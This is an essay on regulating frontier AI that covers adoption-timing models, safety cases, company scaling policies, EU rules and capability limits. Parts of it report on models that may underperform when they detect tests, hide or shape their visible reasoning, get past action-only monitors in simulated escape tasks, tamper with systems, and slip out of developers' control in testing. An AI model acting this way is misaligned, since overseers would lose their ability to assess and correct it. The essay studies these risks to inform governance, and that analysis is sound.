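*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might prove harmful, in which case some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one.

Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology can't abandon it, and the damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces. The best policy is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if output from the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it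 grows at 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should spread more slowly, because they assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when people misuse it. A short delay also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) limit this result to technologies that could do large social damage.

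The most questionable assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society learns about the danger at the same rate however few people use the technology. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is used everywhere. If people learn mostly from use, slow adoption also slows learning, and small early trials become more valuable. The model also leaves out any way to prevent misuse, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent it.

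In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand a technology but never shrink it, and it knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it doesn't bear all the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit. The limit caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence comes in.

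The company can do as it likes below the cap, so the regulator doesn't need to find out everything the company knows. If a company that likes risk chooses to go slower than the law allows, it has probably seen something worrying, and society benefits from its restraint. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, recommends a tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on experiments, which it compares to a regulatory sandbox.

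Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the cap should be, and their model has no rival companies. They also think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training powerful AI looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. The point about learning is fair, but a good outcome doesn't show that a gamble was wise, because one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster still turns out well nine times in ten.

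### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Suppose AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so it's worth taking. A 2 per cent risk costs 12 per cent, which is more than the gain, so people should not use the AI at all.

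How long they should use it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of well-being (logarithmic utility), they should use it for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If extra income loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

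In a second model, people choose once between using AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never using it. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | If AI raises growth to 10 per cent | If it also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% |

Longer lives make such a difference because their value doesn't diminish the way the value of extra income does. Even infinite wealth would raise the 5 per cent figure to only 7 per cent.

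These thresholds are like the one in the decision rule, but they apply to a choice between now and never, so *D* is the whole value of the technology. That is much too high for a decision about a delay. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and notes that many people would disagree. He calls his annual risks "completely made up". Houlden's extension of the model adds the option of a pause. An error in the original code hid some of the best choices, and the corrected version, from August 2025, shows that pausing is worthwhile under some assumptions.

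### The case that delay costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, but he has made a detailed case against waiting too long to build it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

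His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 through medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years per person, the limit would be 33 per cent.

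The average doesn't show how the years of life are distributed. By the same arithmetic, it would be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom doesn't rest his case on this model, and then considers how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk over time. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. The delay gets longer if people care less about the distant future or value their 1,000th year of life less than their 50th.

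Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. He therefore often favours moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. When he adds safety tests to his model, the best launch date depends on the results. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, which is in effect a burden of proof.

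We can use his death toll in the decision rule. If safe superintelligence could prevent every death at once, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million deaths, while a dangerous launch would kill about 8.2 billion people. If a year were enough to find and fix the danger, the government should launch immediately only when *p* is below about 0.75 per cent. So a year of useful safety work is very valuable, even counting every death during the delay.

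The threshold is much higher if nobody could ever make the system safe. The people it killed would then lose only the 40 years they had left, while those who died waiting for a safe system would lose 1,400 years each. Measured in years of life instead of deaths, the threshold would be about 21 per cent. The strength of Bostrom's case therefore depends heavily on how much safety research can achieve in the time available.

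Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction is a far greater loss, and he showed in 2003 that very long delays could then be justified. He says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy, but the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing ahead, a position Häggström calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

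### Who has the evidence?

The decision rule determines who should lose if evidence is missing, while the duty to supply it should depend on who already has evidence and who can easily produce more.

The developer is usually best placed to assess and reduce a frontier model's risks, because it has the model before anyone else and knows how it was trained. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility, including checking the training data for security weaknesses, making the model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards, watching for illegal use and giving the government access for tests before release. Ball was then at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours light regulation, so supporters of precaution are not the only people who hold this view.

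The developer also has reasons to avoid rigorous testing. If the law lets it release a model until someone proves danger, it has the same incentive to avoid tests as American chemical companies under the 1976 law. If the law requires proof of safety, the developer will run tests, but it will prefer ones that its model is likely to pass. A legislature can deal with this by making the developer pay for tests that someone else designs and runs, which also makes errors less likely to be correlated.

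Governments know some things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a biological weapon, and a developer can't judge how dangerous its model's advice would be without some idea of who might use it. After release, evidence of harm is scattered among hospitals, banks and the police. It therefore makes sense for developers to supply evidence about what the model can do, and for governments to supply evidence about threats and collect reports of harm.

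Producing evidence also causes losses. In the example of 1,000 models, releasing nothing gives a total loss of 900, and requiring two tests reduces it to 423. The tests are worth running only if the losses they cause are smaller than the difference, which is nearly half of *D* per model. If testing alone delayed every model for as long as a refusal would, it would do more harm than good.

### The burden on developers

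Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law, through the precautionary principle and the right to life, already obliges governments to regulate AI that might wipe out humanity. They also think it logical to make developers prove their AI is safe, and borrow an argument from Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice. In a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests, he reasoned that whoever creates a threat may hold most of the information about it.

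They make a stronger case for an obligation to act than for moving the burden of proof, which they concede lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Governments can still move it by passing a law, as the EU did for pesticides.

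Druzin and colleagues would also keep AI products off the market until their possible harmful effects are "fully understood". This goes much further than the decision rule. In the example, the risk remaining after two passes was small enough to accept, even though some remained. Nobody fully understands any complex product, and a burden of proof is easier to defend if the developer can meet it.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement has a similar weakness. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had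 also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 per cent wanted work on superhuman AI to stop, either permanently or until it was proven safe.

The statement covers development as well as release, which makes sense if a system could escape or someone could steal it before launch. But it requires scientific consensus and public support, which a developer can't produce by running better tests, and hardly any technology has met such a standard in advance. That standard suits a decision where *H* is the survival of humanity and a mistake can't be undone, but it would be excessive for the next version of a chatbot.

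### The burden on regulators

Some engineers want regulators to wait for evidence of harm but to get much better at finding it. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), a blog post by a chartered engineer who works on complex software, warns of a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that prevent people from reducing the uncertainty. Francis Patterson made the same objection about leaded petrol in 1925.

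The engineer proposes an observatory with access to companies' data, reports of accidents and near misses, and a direct route to authorities that can quickly restrict a product. It could act on test results and near misses before anyone got hurt. Developers would have to hand over evidence, but the authorities would still have to make the case for a restriction. This would work well for harms that start small and give some warning, but much less well if the first clear sign of danger were the catastrophe itself.

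The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have no sound basis, and that restricting powerful models to a few companies could make society more fragile. In the decision rule, resilience reduces *H*. Halving *H* roughly doubles the threshold, so better defences are a reason to permit more, but only once they exist.

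Adam Thierer's permissionless innovation sets a higher bar for regulators, because he accepts strict rules mainly where a grave harm is highly probable. If "highly probable" means a probability above 50 per cent, his standard is right only if releasing a dangerous model is no worse than delaying a safe one. That can't be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, though it may be true of a photo app.

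The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of agreement about existential risk. He would postpone rules aimed at that risk until regulators know more. But he compares the benefits of AI as a whole with the risks of its most dangerous forms. Most of those benefits would still arrive if a few frontier models had to wait for safety tests, so we can infer little about *D* from the certainty of AI's overall benefits.

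Ball proposes a compromise in which private organisations, licensed by the government, would certify developers that choose to meet a higher safety standard. In return, nobody could sue those developers under tort law for harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Release would still be the default, but developers would have a reason to produce evidence. But a developer can stay out, and the threat of lawsuits may not deter it enough. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one a hundred times worse.

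### Nobody knows *p*

The most obvious objection to the decision rule is that nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk from AI at about 10 per cent, but this figure only summarises opinions.

But officials only need to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. Someone who thinks *p* lies between 2 and 50 per cent can apply a 1 per cent threshold without narrowing that range. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure that there is no danger, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that *p* is 10 per cent, has an overall estimate of 1 per cent, which is exactly at the threshold.

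Good tests also reduce the disagreement. Someone who first puts the risk at 50 per cent would still put it at 1.5 per cent after two independent passes, and at 0.2 per cent after a third. An optimist and a pessimist whose first estimates differ by a factor of five may need only one extra test to reach the same decision.

More seriously, people can abuse the rule by inventing a large enough *H*. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, the threshold is zero and no evidence could justify permission. Someone who promises infinite benefits can use the same trick to argue for permission. As Sunstein's paralysis objection implies, refusing a model may itself risk a catastrophe. A legislature can limit such abuse by requiring some credible evidence of how the harm would occur before the rule applies, as the EU judges did in *Pfizer*.

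### Rivals may not wait

Companies often argue that if they hold back, someone else will release a similar model anyway. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the related argument that companies may be unable to do without AI once their competitors have it, even if it makes them only slightly more productive. A law that binds every competitor removes this pressure inside a country but not between countries.

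A rival's release doesn't change the threshold for refusal if the rival's model is just as good and just as dangerous. Society then gets both the benefits and the harm from the rival's model, so refusal avoids less harm and gives up less benefit, in the same proportion. Refusal can therefore still be justified, and only the company loses profits.

The threshold does change if falling behind causes a separate loss to society, such as a military disadvantage. Suppose this loss equals 1, the same as the loss from the delay, and there's a 90 per cent chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model. Refusal then prevents only a tenth of the expected harm but still incurs the whole strategic loss, so the threshold rises from 1 to 11 per cent. That would justify releasing the untested model with a *p* of 10 per cent.

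This is the strongest objection to putting the burden on developers, but it needs evidence that the rival is close behind and that losing the lead would do serious damage. Developers have an interest in exaggerating both. Bostrom adds that a pause could push work towards less scrupulous companies or secret military projects, in which case refusal might increase the danger. An agreement between governments that made the rival less likely to go ahead would lower the threshold again. Testing a model for a few weeks also gives up much less of a lead than refusing it for a year.

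### Delay may also delay defences

A safe and powerful AI could help people defend themselves against other dangers, such as engineered diseases and weaker AI systems in the wrong hands. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence would probably reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is the largest danger, and increase it if the other dangers together are larger.

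The decision rule gives a similar answer. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance during the delay of another catastrophe as bad as *H* that a safe model would have prevented, *D* rises by only about 0.1 and the threshold stays close to 1 per cent. If the chance is 1 per cent, the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The need for defences therefore justifies extra risk from AI only up to roughly the amount of risk that a safe model would remove.

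Bostrom also warns that if developers stop training models while chips and algorithms keep improving, ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in capability that leaves society no time to adapt. This is a stronger objection to a long general pause than to holding back one model until it passes its tests.

A government could also give defenders a head start by letting hospitals, vaccine researchers and security teams use a model under supervision before the general public can. Defenders would lose less time, and the developer would learn from real use and could still withdraw the model if something went wrong. The burden of proof could be lighter than for a public release, because there would be fewer users and less potential damage.

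## Can a frontier developer prove that a model is safe enough?

A developer can't prove that a frontier model will never do serious harm, but it can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear operators have to make safety cases, and theirs are often convincing because engineers understand most of the ways a plant can fail. AI developers can make a decent case for a weak or closely guarded model, but the evidence gets weaker as models become more capable. In most places, the developer still decides whether its own case is good enough.

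### What goes into a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim that names the system, the use and the amount of risk. For example, a developer could claim that offering the model on its own website, with certain filters, raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by less than a stated amount. Simply claiming that the model is safe would be too vague to test. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true and supplies evidence for each, so a critic can point to the exact step that fails.

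Someone also has to judge the case. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to get a regulator to accept a safety case for every installation. The operator writes the case because it knows the platform best, and the regulator looks for flaws.

A safety case can be worthless if its reviewers don't scrutinize it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written a safety case for the aircraft, and an outside adviser had signed it off. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, found in 2009 that the case had left many hazards unresolved. He found that everyone involved had assumed a plane with a thirty-year record must be safe, and that the case was written to support that conclusion.

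### Nuclear plants and AI models

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before training a frontier model, much as companies do when they build and operate nuclear plants. But the evidence available in the two industries is very different.

A nuclear engineer lists the events that could overheat the reactor core, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, and uses physical tests and decades of operating experience to estimate how often each happens. A pump works the same way during an inspection as at any other time. If a pump and its independent backup each fail once in every 100 times they are needed, both should fail together once in 10,000 times. Engineers combine many such figures into an estimate for the whole plant. American regulators use a benchmark for severe core damage of about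 once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

These calculations can still be badly wrong. The operator of the Fukushima plant had prepared for a tsunami of less than six metres. Backup generators were supposed to make a total loss of power very unlikely, but in 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site and knocked out most of them at once. Investigators could at least identify what the engineers had missed, and other plants could then check their own defences.

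AI developers have no comparable list of failures. They mostly rely on evaluations, in which testers ask a model to perform dangerous tasks and record whether it succeeds. A model that succeeds has the ability, but one that fails may have it too. The testers may have written poor prompts, given the model too few tools or stopped too early, or the model may have detected the test and performed below its ability. Even an accurate result can go out of date, because users may later find better prompts or give the model better software.

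A developer whose model fails every dangerous task can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in question. Once the model is capable enough to cause it, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards would prevent the harm. For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, the developer could also argue that the model wouldn't try, but the evidence for that is especially weak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

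### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't help novices much in making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a suitable test, in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with or without the model. Before the test, the developer commits to the claim that the model raises a novice's chance of success by no more than ten percentage points. The numbers in this example are invented.

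The developer recruits 120 novices and gives half of them the model. Six of the 60 without it succeed (10 per cent), compared with nine of the 60 with it (15 per cent). The observed increase is five percentage points, but with so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a decrease of about seven points to an increase of about 17.

This trial is not enough to prove that the model helps novices, because the interval includes zero, or that it adds no more than ten points, because the interval extends to 17. The outcome therefore depends on whether the regulator has to prove the first claim or the developer has to prove the second. With the same success rates, the developer would need about 335 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to ten points.

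The result also depends on what the comparison group can use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to measure increases in risk against an appropriate base case. If the comparison group has last year's best model, each new model may seem to add little risk, even though ten such models in a row add a lot. A regulator could prevent this by limiting the comparison group to tools that were available on a fixed date.

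A developer that has failed to show that its model is harmless by itself might turn to the model's safeguards. If testers make 300 attempts to get forbidden help past the filters and all of them fail, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. But if the true rate were 1 per cent, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The developer therefore also needs evidence that it notices and bans persistent attackers, that they can't simply open new accounts, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without the filters.

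A good judge would also ask whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers, and whether trained biologists would gain more from the model than novices do. The developer would need separate cases for cyberattacks and other dangers. This is a lot of work, but a developer could do most of it for misuse by novices. A claim that a model won't escape human control is much harder to test, since nobody can safely run a realistic trial.

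### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Companies have written their own rules for making such decisions. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Raman and colleagues recount that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

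Anthropic tested its approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. These made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model didn't need these protections, but it was unsure whether Opus 4 did. *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company's policy allowed it to use "a higher standard than we are sure is needed".

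According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID.

In precautionary terms, Anthropic put the burden of proof on itself. Because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, it acted as if the model were above it. The precaution was fairly cheap, because Anthropic could still sell the model. The policy would have faced a harder test if the uncertainty had required Anthropic to withhold a finished product.

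In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. As the Obsolete article points out, the policy in force in May 2025 contained no public definition of ASL-4, yet Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards, a claim outsiders couldn't check without a published threshold.

### How the policy has changed

Anthropic later acknowledged in its log of policy updates that ruling out that a model had reached a capability threshold was becoming more difficult and subjective. The version of the policy it released in February 2026 relies on a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, and it separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some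 people. He added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, including if competitors didn't make similar commitments.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports would make Anthropic more transparent but would still depend largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

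Outside review has since become somewhat stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic lists version 3.4, in force since July, as its current policy. In August, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described a report in which the company raised its risk rating for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent security incidents involving its own models.

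Anthropic now gives outsiders more evidence but makes weaker promises about what it will do if the evidence is bad. It can still choose to hold models back, as it did on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). However, the pause is voluntary, so the company can also end it.

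### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring developers to give a public authority a safety case. It covers systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. Under a draft that Raman and colleagues quote, developers were to describe when development and deployment "will not proceed" because safeguards are insufficient.

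The final version, from July 2025, is more explicit. A developer that signs it must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, leave a safety margin, and then decide whether the model's risks meet those criteria. It may develop, release or use the model only if they do. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining the decision and must usually let independent evaluators test the model.

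The code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, though. Two developers could apply different criteria to equally dangerous models and both decide to go ahead. The AI Office can challenge their reasoning, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. Most leading American developers signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

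### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could move past each limit only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. This would put the burden of proof on developers long before they decide whether to release a model.

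Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit in their proposal should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), a researcher on online learning, dismissed the essay, in a short commentary of the same title, as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, since governments could fill the gaps. Until they do, each company would decide for itself whether it had proved its model safe enough.

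OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), supports this measure by arguing that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence.

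Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on its own private code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, places the next important range of capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

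Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, four days after the essay by Altman and Brockman. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but sees serious drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers and can make it much more capable. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's internal index of capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. A limit on loss could also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

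Companies could also game the measure, and they can't compare their figures while each tests its models on its own code. An outside body could make the figures comparable by keeping a secret set of texts and testing every model on it, but that wouldn't solve the problem with reinforcement learning. Loss could therefore be an early warning that a model needs closer study, but a developer can't use a high loss as proof that its model is safe. Kaplan competes with OpenAI, but the comparison of the two models supports him. His own suggestions include independent testers and evaluators who work inside the companies.

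### When models become harder to monitor

OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its written reasoning and checking its actions. A developer can then argue that even if its model tried to do something harmful, the monitor would detect it in time.

Evidence for that argument is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The UK AISI, which tests frontier models before release, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated enclosures,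 the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

This is a problem for safety cases because it happens just as models become too capable for developers to argue that they can't do harm. Developers then need better evidence about their safeguards, but visible reasoning, one of their main sources of evidence, is deteriorating. The institute's researchers don't think other methods can fully replace it yet. Developers could keep using the kinds of training that leave reasoning readable, even if another method would produce a stronger model, but that has a commercial cost.

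### When the developer is also the judge

A company that judges its own safety case profits from finding the model safe. It can favour easy tests, and it can decide which results to publish, as the Ethyl Corporation could with the government's study of leaded petrol. Even honest staff who have spent a year building a model may read an ambiguous result as evidence that it is safe, as the people who assessed the Nimrod aircraft did.

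Companies also try to shape the rules that others will use to judge them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who found some of OpenAI's policy ideas on auditing and incident reports useful. But he pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for industry-friendly policies. Brockman, who signed the November proposal for limits, is a major donor to the committee.

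*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get much the same access as employees. They can see failed tests that would never appear in a published report. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. A legal requirement would be much better than an invitation, because a company can withdraw an invitation when the findings become inconvenient.

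### Five ways to assign the burden

The table compares five arrangements for frontier AI. Real laws often combine them.

| Arrangement | Who proves what, and to whom | Standard | If the proof fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency only | The developer tells the public how it manages risk | Honest and complete disclosure | A fine, but the model stays available | An honest developer can release a dangerous model |
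| Safety case to a regulator | The developer argues to the regulator that its model is acceptably safe | The argument survives expert criticism | The regulator can order changes or withdrawal | Scarce experts may depend on the companies they judge |
| Approval before training or release | The developer persuades the regulator in advance | Risk below a stated level | No training, or no release | Delay, which large firms can afford most easily |
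| Liability with compulsory insurance | The developer persuades an insurer beforehand; a victim persuades a court afterwards | For the insurer, a risk worth covering; for the court, usually more likely than not | No insurance and so no release, or no compensation for the victim | The worst disasters would cost more than any policy covers |
| Prohibition until shown safe | Whoever wants the ban lifted persuades the legislature | Broad agreement or near certainty | The ban continues | Lost benefits, and work that moves abroad |

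Transparency is the least expensive arrangement and the least burdensome for small developers and open models, whose weights anyone can download. Leading companies have also found it the easiest to accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would build on state disclosure laws such as California's. A company that drafts its own regulation may well propose duties it already meets. Those duties can still be useful, but legislators should ask what the draft leaves out.

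A regulator that reviews safety cases can examine a company's argument that its new model is safe, as well as check whether the company kept its promises. This requires people who can find flaws in such arguments, and most of them work for a few companies or hope to. The regulator might come to share the industry's assumptions or accept long documents in place of good evidence. Publishing the cases, except for details that would help attackers or thieves, would let outside researchers look for mistakes too.

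Belfield would go further over time. He suggests that regulators might have to approve certain training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, and then decide separately whether to allow the model's release. A developer that refused oversight wouldn't be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run. He argues that the burden would be small because only a few very rich companies can afford frontier training, and they already plan it carefully.

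Approval before training makes more sense if a model can do damage before release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, although the paper does not seek to impose requirements. According to The Rupture Brief, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of agents in testing at least 80 times. If even some of these allegations are true, a safety case filed just before release would come too late. But before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to argue from forecasts and its containment plans.

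An approval requirement would affect open models the most. Their developers can't rely on safeguards that other people can remove, so they would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or adds little to what people can already get. Many capable models might never pass, and researchers would lose models they can inspect and modify.

A country that restricts its own open developers would still face open models from elsewhere. UK AISI found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI expects open models to approach today's frontier and describes the time before then as a chance for defenders to strengthen important systems. OpenAI mostly sells closed models and would gain from rules that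 keep open ones out, but AISI's measurements support its forecast. A national restriction could therefore give defenders several months, but probably not permanent protection.

Compulsory insurance gives insurers a financial reason to examine the safety evidence, without requiring the government to judge each model. But American insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress required operators to buy the insurance that was available and capped their liability. Coverage now totals roughly $16 billion, including a pool to which all reactor owners contribute after an accident. An AI developer could buy insurance against ordinary cyber losses, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic.

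A ban gives the most protection if everyone obeys it. But like the Philippine ban on eggplant trials, it can block the research that might justify lifting it. A ban could allow research under strict containment, though it would give less protection as the permitted systems became more capable.

### Raising the burden with capability and irreversibility

Legislatures could require only disclosure for most frontier models, a safety case once a model might help someone kill many people, and approval if the developer of such a model also wants to publish its weights. A company could start with internal tests, then give access to a few vetted users, then open the model to the public on its own servers, and perhaps publish the weights much later. Evidence from each step could support the next, which would be harder to undo.

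This approach reflects the fact that some mistakes have worse consequences than others, but it needs triggers that define when a developer's burden rises. Raman and colleagues discuss triggers based on computing power, capability and risk, and OpenAI's proposal adds one based on loss.

| Trigger | When the developer knows it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Before training | Better methods get more ability from the same computing power |
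| Loss | During pretraining | It ignores later training, and companies measure it differently |
| Results of capability tests | Once there is a model to test | The tests can miss abilities |
| Probability and size of the harm | After the developer has studied the model and its safeguards | Estimates for rare catastrophes vary enormously |

Triggers that a regulator can check early, such as computing power, are poor guides to danger, and those that come closest to measuring it arrive late and are hard to verify. Belfield defends computing power as a practical proxy because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. But he assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger training runs, and says his proposals would be less convincing if better algorithms changed that. The difference between GPT-4o and o1 shows how much ability can come from later training.

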